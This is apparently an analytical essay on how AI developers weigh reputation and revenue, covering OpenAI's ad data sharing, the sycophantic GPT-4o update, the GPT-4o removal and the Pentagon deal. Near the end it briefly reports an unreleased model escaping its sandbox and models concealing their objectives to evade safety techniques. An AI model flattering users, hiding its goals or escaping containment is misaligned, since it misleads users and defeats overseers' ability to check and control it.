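OpenAI also shares some basic commercial and browsing information with these partners, such as whether a person signed up for the free tier or visited a page about a particular OpenAI product. It does not share users' conversations or the documents, images and videos they upload.

OpenAI says the identifiers don't show a person's "real life identity", which is true only in a limited sense. A hash turns an email address into a string of letters and numbers that is very hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. A social network that already has a user's address can hash it too and match the result to her account. It can then show her an ad for ChatGPT Pro, and in the process it can learn that she uses ChatGPT for free. OpenAI acknowledges that partners can match people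 this way, which is the purpose of sending the data.

EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the April change a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, while noting that the new policy did not authorise sales. Calling it a departure goes too far, because OpenAI is the advertiser here and pays the social network for the ad. No company that advertises in ChatGPT receives the user's identifiers through this arrangement. Still, American state privacy laws classify what OpenAI does as "sharing for cross-context behavioral advertising", a category separate from selling, and give people the right to refuse it. Someone who heard in January that her data was "protected" might reasonably not have expected a social network to learn that she had an account.

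OpenAI switched marketing cookies on by default for free ChatGPT users, according to Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, so users who don't want them have to opt out. The control is under "Marketing Privacy" in the account's data settings, but someone who isn't logged in has to opt out separately in each browser. Personalised ads in ChatGPT have a different setting, and a user who turns off only those may think she has turned off the cookies too.

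The data that advertisers send to OpenAI matters more for the ads inside ChatGPT. In April, OpenAI described advertisers' reports of purchases as a way to measure and improve how well ads work. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, also includes using advertisers' information to show people more relevant ads. So for users who have agreed to personalised ads, what they do in a shop can influence the ads they see in ChatGPT.

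The American policy has since changed again. The current version took effect on 10 September, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It covers collecting Free and Go users' advertising history and interests, and using personal data to show them targeted ads. OpenAI had published three versions of the policy in seven months without changing the product's principles.

### What backs the promises

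OpenAI wrote its advertising principles and can change them. Anyone with a free account can check whether ads are labelled or appear beside a question about depression, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI optimises for time spent or how it handles conflicts between trust and revenue. According to Search Engine Land, Asad Awan, who works on ads at OpenAI, said the company ranks user trust first, then value to users, then value to advertisers, with revenue last. That order is sensible, although the people applying it also have a revenue target.

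American law gives OpenAI's public promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, including about how they use data. In 2011, it accused Facebook of promising not to share users' personal information with advertisers and then sharing it. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted an order forbidding further misrepresentation. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. OpenAI's specific promises therefore expose it to a real legal risk. But the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and Facebook's penalty came eight years after its settlement.

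If a hotel chain secretly paid OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend its hotels as impartial advice, that would be a fairly clear violation, because OpenAI would be breaking its own promise and disguising an ad. A case would be much harder to bring if ChatGPT had gradually come to encourage shopping more because OpenAI kept the versions that earned more. The FTC would probably need internal records showing that OpenAI chose those versions for the income, after telling users that it optimised answers for what was most helpful to them.

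European law has more effect on how the ads work. Under OpenAI's European policy, personalised ads require users' consent, which they can withdraw. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, OpenAI asks users before it starts using their activity and the context of their conversations. If they decline, it chooses ads from the current topic and a few other signals. In the United States, personalisation is on by default, and users who dislike it have to find the setting and turn it off.

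A European who refuses personalised ads can pay for a plan without ads, accept a free version with lower limits, or see what OpenAI calls generic ads. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent, although users have a right to object. The European policy has no equivalent of the American policy's clause about sharing data with marketing partners.

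These "generic" ads can still be personal. OpenAI may use the user's location, device, the time of day and the current chat to choose them. On most websites, an ad based on the page someone is reading is fairly impersonal because the page reveals little about the reader, but a chat can reveal that the user is getting divorced and has $3,000 left. Refusing consent keeps a user's old conversations and purchases out of the ad system, but not the current conversation.

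The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does set stricter limits on using information about subjects such as health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company's legitimate interests are not enough to justify using it. OpenAI's ban on ads near personal health and politics fits that rule. The examples on its help page do not include religion or sexual orientation, but the page does not present them as a complete list. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious violations, so a mistake could cost OpenAI more than it earned from the ads.

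In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI also instructed them not to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of their own. This rule supports answer independence more directly than a privacy policy can, because it concerns what the model says. But the Model Spec is still a company document, and it doesn't address how OpenAI's staff weigh revenue when they decide which model to release.

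The outside audits of ChatGPT's ads have examined where the ads appear and who sees them. Checking whether ads affect answers is much harder. A researcher could put the same questions to two free accounts, one with ads switched off, and compare hundreds of replies. A consistent difference in favour of advertisers would be alarming. But if advertising had influenced the training of a model that serves both accounts, both would receive similarly slanted answers, and the comparison would not reveal the slant.

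## Release decisions shaped by fear of headlines and of losing users

Worry about the public's reaction has often influenced chatbot developers' decisions to hold back, rush out or withdraw products that carry no advertising. A developer can fear headlines, meaning criticism from journalists, politicians and others who may never use the product. It can also fear losing users, who may leave without anyone writing about it. With OpenAI's model GPT-4o, avoiding one of these dangers meant risking the other.

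An outcry is not always the main reason a company changes course two days later, even if it is the obvious one. Executives' statements and internal documents are better evidence of motive than timing is, although executives tend to give their more flattering reasons.

### Google's chatbot before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 Google had a working chatbot, built on a language model called LaMDA, but kept it from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and within weeks Google's employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which relays a CNBC report. They worried about answers that sounded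 right but were badly wrong. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

The executives gave this motive themselves, and it makes sense. People use Google to find out what is true, so a wrong answer damages it more than it would damage a company few people had heard of a month earlier. Gizmodo also contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose. Still, Pichai and Dean were answering staff who suspected Google of being slow, so they had a reason to describe the delay as caution rather than indecision. Google may also have been protecting its search ads, though that is only an inference from how it makes money.

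Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In a promotional video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but an observatory in Chile had taken one in 2004. Reuters (2023) was the first to point out the mistake, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

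That loss can't be attributed solely to one false sentence about a telescope. Reuters also mentioned a company event that had failed to impress and a wider worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. TechCentral, which carried a longer version of the story, noted that the shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so after a fall of about 8% they were still up roughly 6%. If investors were punishing Google for being behind, its caution in 2022 contributed to the loss, as did its haste in 2023.

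Google's efforts to avoid embarrassment then went too far and caused a new one. In February 2024 it gave Gemini, which had replaced Bard, a new tool for making pictures. Users soon posted images from the tool that showed German soldiers from 1943 as Black or Asian, and Google paused all images of people about three weeks after the launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, wrote that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

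Google probably tuned Gemini this way because critics had attacked earlier image generators for reproducing stereotypes. It seems to have paused pictures of people because of the ridicule and offence they caused, and there is no obvious sign that it was losing users over them. The pause did Google little harm, since Gemini could still draw everything else. About six months later, Google began letting some paying users make pictures of people again.

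### A watermark that users might resent

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, that a detector can find. In a simple version, a secret key splits the words a model could write next into two halves, with a new split at every word, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. Ordinary text would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 tries, so chance is a very poor explanation for a count that high.

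In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. Staff had argued about it for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about one. An insider told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

OpenAI had evidence of how both the public and its users felt about detecting AI text. In a worldwide survey that it commissioned in April 2023, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Willison (2024). But nearly 30% of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*. Releasing the watermark would probably have earned OpenAI some good headlines, since many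 people were worried about students using AI to cheat, but withholding it avoided annoying ChatGPT's users.

The 30% figure is a poor guide to how much use OpenAI would have lost. If those users were typical and each cut back by a third, total use would fall by 10%. Some might not have cut back at all, and the loss would have depended heavily on whether rival chatbots had watermarks too.

Many people infer that OpenAI withheld the watermark because of the survey, and The Decoder (2024) thought concern for OpenAI's business was the likely reason. OpenAI gave other reasons. It said the watermark could survive light paraphrasing but was weaker against more thorough changes, such as putting the text through a translation system. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*, a spokesperson told the Journal that some employees also worried the watermark would stigmatise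 people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. Even if the detector correctly identified ChatGPT's text, a teacher or employer might hold legitimate help against the writer.

Both objections are reasonable, but even if translation defeats the watermark, it would still catch many people who paste text unchanged. OpenAI also faced little public pressure to release the watermark for most of the time it was ready, because few people outside the company knew how advanced the work was. After the Journal's report, OpenAI said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives.

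### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though its own testers had doubts about it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the merits of what they said. OpenAI withdrew it within days and gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

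In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the older signals make up 80% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If the older signals and user feedback count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

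The decision to release the update is unusually well documented because New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested several versions on small groups of users. People preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it "felt off" because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

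OpenAI's account broadly matches this. The company says it had to choose between good test results and the subjective doubts of a few experts, that it went with the users, and that "this was the wrong call". It says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had a more specific warning than the company later admitted.

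Users began mocking the update almost immediately. One user asked ChatGPT about a soggy cereal café, and it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an older version on Monday.

OpenAI said it withdrew the update because the model's behaviour had not met its expectations, and it acknowledged risks to users' mental health. The speed of the withdrawal suggests that ridicule mattered too. Fear of losing users is a less likely motive, because people had come back more often in tests of the update.

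The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. So it withdrew the version that people were laughing at and kept a milder one that attracted less attention.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

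### Removing GPT-4o, restoring it and removing it again

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without notice. GPT-5's replies were less flattering and challenged delusional ideas. Many people who liked GPT-4o found GPT-5 cold and protested under the hashtag #Keep4o.

A day later, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it, according to Willison (2025). By 12 August, all paying users had it again. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", Fortune (2025) reported.

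Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag over nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called the loss "a huge blow". Lai argues that the removal of choice turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights.

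The posts are consistent with that argument but don't prove it. Lai measured both the sense of lost choice and the language of rights by searching for phrases in the same posts, so some association was almost bound to appear. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they represent the most committed protesters. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers many more posts, apparently about 57,000 that could be classified. Roughly 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o or about OpenAI's response and whether to trust it, and about 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

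Users can also turn against a release because of its terms. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic model whose release worsened opinion on Reddit, and one complaint was about new weekly usage limits.

OpenAI's reversal in August is a fairly clear case of fear of losing users. Altman said he was responding to feedback and would watch usage, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Restoring it made further bad coverage more likely, though, because newspapers had been reporting on people who developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT, and GPT-4o was the model most closely linked to those reports.

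It is less clear whether OpenAI removed GPT-4o because of those reports. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima places the removal in that context, but OpenAI presented GPT-5 simply as a better model. Replacing an old model with a new one is also routine, and it saves the developer from running both.

Pressure to keep users happy grew that autumn. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. The same month, Altman said publicly that some users really loved GPT-4o and that it was harming others. He promised that paying adults could keep using it for now.

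OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason: officials had said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain the model's potential for harm.

Both reasons could be true, since low use made a safer choice easier. But the 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. If about 5% of users paid that much, as in July 2025, then 0.1% of all users was about 2% of those who had the option. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people used GPT-4o, based on 100 million daily users, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.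 The higher figure is more plausible for a service with more than 800 million weekly users.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then it also faced 13 consolidated lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits forced OpenAI to act. They have an interest in saying so, but courts can order a company to pay damages and hand over internal documents, so a lawsuit is a stronger threat than bad press.

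### Adult conversations, promised and postponed

OpenAI's hesitation over sexual content began before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was using OpenAI's technology, and many users were falling in love with their companions and having sexual conversations with them. Some OpenAI employees thought this was risky for vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. In 2021, OpenAI banned other companies from using its tools for adult content.

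Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI has still not released the feature.

| Date | Status of the adult mode | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Announced for December | Adults should be free to choose |
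| January 2026 | Still in development; age prediction working in most markets | "Treating adults like adults" |
| Early March 2026 | Delayed again | Other upgrades had higher priority |
| Late March 2026 | On hold indefinitely | A focus on other products, and a need for research |
| September 2026 | No launch date | None reported |

The explanation for the early March delay comes from TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. For the later hold, TechSpot reports that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products, while Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) says the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the project still had no date in September.

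The Financial Times reported that staff, advisers and investors had all objected to an erotic version of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This is consistent with a fear of headlines, especially among investors, because OpenAI was considering a public share sale. But OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, that week, which supports its claim that it was cutting back on side projects.

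The call for research may have been sincere too. OpenAI had already worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, but a developer still has good reason to be careful with a feature likely to deepen people's attachment.

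Altman announced the adult mode in the same month as the Code Orange, and the timing suggests OpenAI may have hoped it would help win back users. xAI's Grok already offered a "Spicy" mode, so people who wanted this kind of content could get it elsewhere. Even so, the delays caused far less uproar than there had been over GPT-4o, since nobody had yet used ChatGPT's adult mode or built habits and attachments around it, as people had with GPT-4o.

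### The campaign over the Pentagon agreement

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement for classified work. OpenAI said that it also objected to both uses and that its contract guarded against them better.

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. It says it went ahead because it thought the American military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the AI companies.

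Many people saw the agreement as OpenAI profiting from a rival's principles. A Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, and an Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Donald Trump.

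The app research company Sensor Tower published estimates of what users did next. The table shows day-to-day changes in the United States, as reported by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% |
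| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

A rise of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before. Lee doesn't say how many people that was. If 0.1% of users normally deleted the app each day, about 0.4% would have deleted it that day. Someone who deletes the app can still use ChatGPT on the web.

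The less dramatic figures are more useful. ChatGPT's downloads rose on Friday and fell on Saturday and Sunday, leaving Sunday's total only about 6% below Thursday's. Lee puts Sunday's daily users just 2% below the previous week's. She also reports a 17% fall in website visits, but she compares with a Monday, and people may use ChatGPT less at weekends.

Claude's daily users rose about 27% in three days, and it reached first place in Apple's American app store. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so if 1% of its users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Claude had also been climbing the rankings before the dispute came to a head, from 124th on 28 January to a little over 20 places from the top by 22 February. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign against chatbot ads ran during those weeks, so some of the rise may have come from the quarrel over advertising.

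OpenAI changed its agreement with the Pentagon within three days of announcing it. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left a gap for data that companies sell openly, such as people's locations and browsing histories. The new text bars deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the changes, the two sides had not yet formally signed them.

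The new terms are a real but limited improvement. They forbid "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the government could argue that information it picked up incidentally was allowed. OpenAI kept the contract, including a clause that allows the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes".

There is good evidence that criticism prompted these changes. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract after the backlash, according to Axios, and he told employees that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". There is much less evidence that the uninstalls were decisive. OpenAI acted before it could know whether the users who had left would return. Altman also apologized to his staff first, and losing researchers to Anthropic might have hurt OpenAI more than losing free users.

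Developers can't always have the goodwill of both their users and the government. Anthropic's refusal hurt it too, because it lost the contract and faced a threat that the government would label it a "supply chain risk".

The number of people who left ChatGPT for good is hard to determine. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who named Claude was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April, an increase of about 3.5 million people among the country's roughly 265 million adults. The upward trend was statistically significant by itself, but not after a correction for testing ten services at once. The first survey began four days after OpenAI's announcement, so the surveys did not measure how many people used Claude beforehand. Epoch AI does not attribute the rise to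 any particular event.

ChatGPT was already losing market share for other reasons. It went from 69.1% of the American market for chatbot apps in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, which called the boycott a "rounding error" in OpenAI's business. Nolan (2026) reported the decline in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* three weeks before the agreement. ChatGPT's worldwide user total kept growing in 2026, which can happen despite a falling share if the whole market is growing. That growth could still hide a lasting loss among the Americans who took part in the boycott.

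## Which harms reputational risk prevents and which it misses

A developer that breaks a promise to its users benefits immediately, while any damage to its reputation comes later. Fear of that damage is more likely to keep the developer honest when the gain is small, the damage would be large and the public is likely to find out.

### Reputation as a guarantee

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that its managers care only about money, and that if it cheats one customer, all the others hear about it and stop buying. Even then, the company may cheat if competition has pushed its price down to the cost of production, because it makes no extra profit on future sales and so loses nothing when customers leave. It keeps its promise only if the future profit it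 would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

Users of a chatbot often don't hear about a broken promise, so the chance of exposure has to be added to the comparison. The developer keeps its promise if

G < p × V

where G is the gain from breaking it, V is the value of the future business it would lose if the public found out, and p is the chance that the public does.

Suppose a developer could earn $10 million by secretly steering users toward sponsors, but would lose $60 million in future profit if the story came out. The developer does better by staying honest if the chance of exposure, p, is above 10 ÷ 60, or about 16.7%. The expected loss is $10.8 million when p is 18%, which exceeds the gain, but it falls to $5.7 million when p is 9.5%, making it more profitable to cheat.

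These values of p are close to the detection scores for open and hidden persuasion in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but a user noticing persuasion is different from the public finding out about it. Many users could suspect a recommendation without proof. One researcher who compares thousands of answers, or an employee with a copy of the contract, could also expose what every user had missed.

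If ten employees know about the steering and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, p is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and the developer cheats. If each employee's chance rises to 2%, p becomes 18.3% and the developer stays honest, even though users are no more likely to notice the steering.

The rule doesn't account for conscience, which some people at these companies clearly have. It can show where reputation gives a company a reason to behave well, but is less useful for predicting what a particular company will do.

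It also suggests that reputation protects free users less than subscribers. If a free user costs more to serve than she brings in, the company loses no profit when she leaves. Her main protection is that a scandal could also drive away subscribers, business customers and staff. Klein and Leffler make a similar point about companies with many products. If disappointed customers stop buying all of them, the company risks its whole business each time it sells one.

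### Embarrassing failures and hidden ones

When anyone can take a screenshot of a failure, p is close to 1, and a developer will work hard to avoid the failure even if it does little harm. When a failure is hidden, p is low, so the developer has less reason to prevent it. Reputational risk is also weaker against slow harms, because a distant loss counts for less. If exposure would come only after eight years and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a V of $60 million is worth $28 million today, and p would have to exceed 36% to keep the developer honest.

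OpenAI's record on advertising fits this fairly well. Outsiders can at least partly check the rules it kept through October 2026, such as labelling, while the rules it changed, such as how it ranks ads, are harder for users to observe. But the rules it kept are also the ones that protect people most, so OpenAI may have kept them for that reason. The most worrying prediction, that a developer will gradually let ad income influence how its model answers, is the hardest to test from outside.

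Other releases show the same pattern. OpenAI quickly switched off app suggestions that only looked like ads. It also withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that people were mocking, but the earlier version it restored was sycophantic too.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of hidden practices that came to light. The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to private recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in. Vox found that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI dropped those clauses. The clauses had lowered p, the chance of exposure, by silencing the people most likely to know about a problem. These cases don't show how often hidden practices are exposed, because nobody can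 count the ones that stay secret.

### Newcomers and followers

A company with little reputation to lose would be expected to take more risks than an established one. Google's caution with its chatbot in 2022 fits this prediction, but the order in which companies introduced advertising does not. Microsoft and Google sold ads around AI answers long before OpenAI did, probably because people already expected ads on a search page. How much a company stands to lose depends on what users think they have been promised as well as on how much business it has.

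A developer should lose less by following a rival's launch than by going first, because unhappy users then have fewer places to go. In the example, if V falls from $60 million to $40 million, p has to exceed 25% instead of 16.7% for the developer to stay honest. Google followed ChatGPT quickly with Bard, and it was open to ads in Gemini two months after ChatGPT's ads began. But Google had its own reasons to want the income, and the timing alone can't show that OpenAI's launch changed its mind.

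For Anthropic, ChatGPT's ads made holding back more valuable, since they turned the absence of ads into a selling point.

### Whether the Super Bowl campaign binds Anthropic

A public pledge should raise V, because a company that breaks it looks dishonest as well as greedy. Spending heavily to publicize the pledge may raise V further. Klein and Leffler argue that expensive advertising reassures customers because it makes sense only if the company expects large profits later, which it would lose by cheating. The company's incentive to keep its word comes from the future business that depends on its good name, not from the money already spent, which is gone either way.

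By this reasoning, Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign made its pledge more binding. It led people to expect Claude to have no ads, and it gave rivals and reporters commercials to replay if Anthropic changed its mind. The effect is strongest for an open reversal, because everybody would notice it. A secret deal with a sponsor would now cause a bigger scandal if exposed, but the campaign did not make such a deal easier to discover.

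It is hard to tell how much the campaign matters, because Anthropic has little to gain from ads at present, so its promise is easy to keep. Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If that ratio held worldwide and Anthropic earned as much per user from ads as OpenAI did at its December rate of $3 billion a year, ads would bring in about $440 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.555 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, so ads would add about 1% to annual revenue at that pace.

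On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Rijo found no advertising plan in the filing, but did find that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the share sale and these commitments could make it harder for Anthropic to keep refusing ads, especially as advertisers grow more interested in Claude's users.

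Outside shareholders could not force Anthropic to sell ads. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect most of the board. But the people who can resist shareholders can also drop the pledge themselves. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't settle whether Claude should carry ads, and a board could argue, as OpenAI does, that ads widen access.

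Courts may give some advertised promises more force. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, reports that a US judge allowed key claims over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" to Claude Max subscribers to proceed and dismissed others. The ruling does not mean that Anthropic misled anyone. A promise of a specific increase in usage is also easier to test than a pledge to stay free of ads, particularly one that allows for a change of policy.

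### Harm larger than the company

Reputational risk may fail to prevent a disaster even if everyone is sure to learn what happened, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $60 billion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing the world $6 trillion. The precaution is worth it for the world, because it prevents an expected $60 billion of harm. But the developer can lose at most its own $60 billion, so its expected loss is at most $600 million. If it considered only its own losses, it would not spend the $10 billion.

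Anthropic describes a similar gap in its filing, warning that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The filing also says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they are. If the developer can't detect a fault, its employees have nothing to reveal, and p is close to zero until the fault causes harm.

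Reputation also restrains a company less when the company doesn't expect a long future. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a company will close, the prospect of later sales can't keep it honest in the final period or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier one. Reputation can still work if nobody knows the date. AI developers are not about to close, but some expect the contest between them to be decided soon. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. A company that believes this has less reason to worry about what customers will think of it in ten years.

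### The pauses and resignations of autumn 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026 over safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, it attributed the first slowdown to a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

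These are good reasons to slow down, but OpenAI was also under political pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether it would have slowed down if the incident had stayed private.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views within about a day (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic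 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon's case shows how much attention one employee can attract, but he mainly gave his opinion of risks that both companies had already discussed publicly. Hubinger's reply may have been more damaging, because he still worked at Anthropic. The company does not seem to have lost much business over it, which suggests that customers don't always punish a company for admitting a danger, even a very large one.

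Within days, Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing its research, because it can use the chips to serve customers. The concern could still be sincere, but the shortage makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge.

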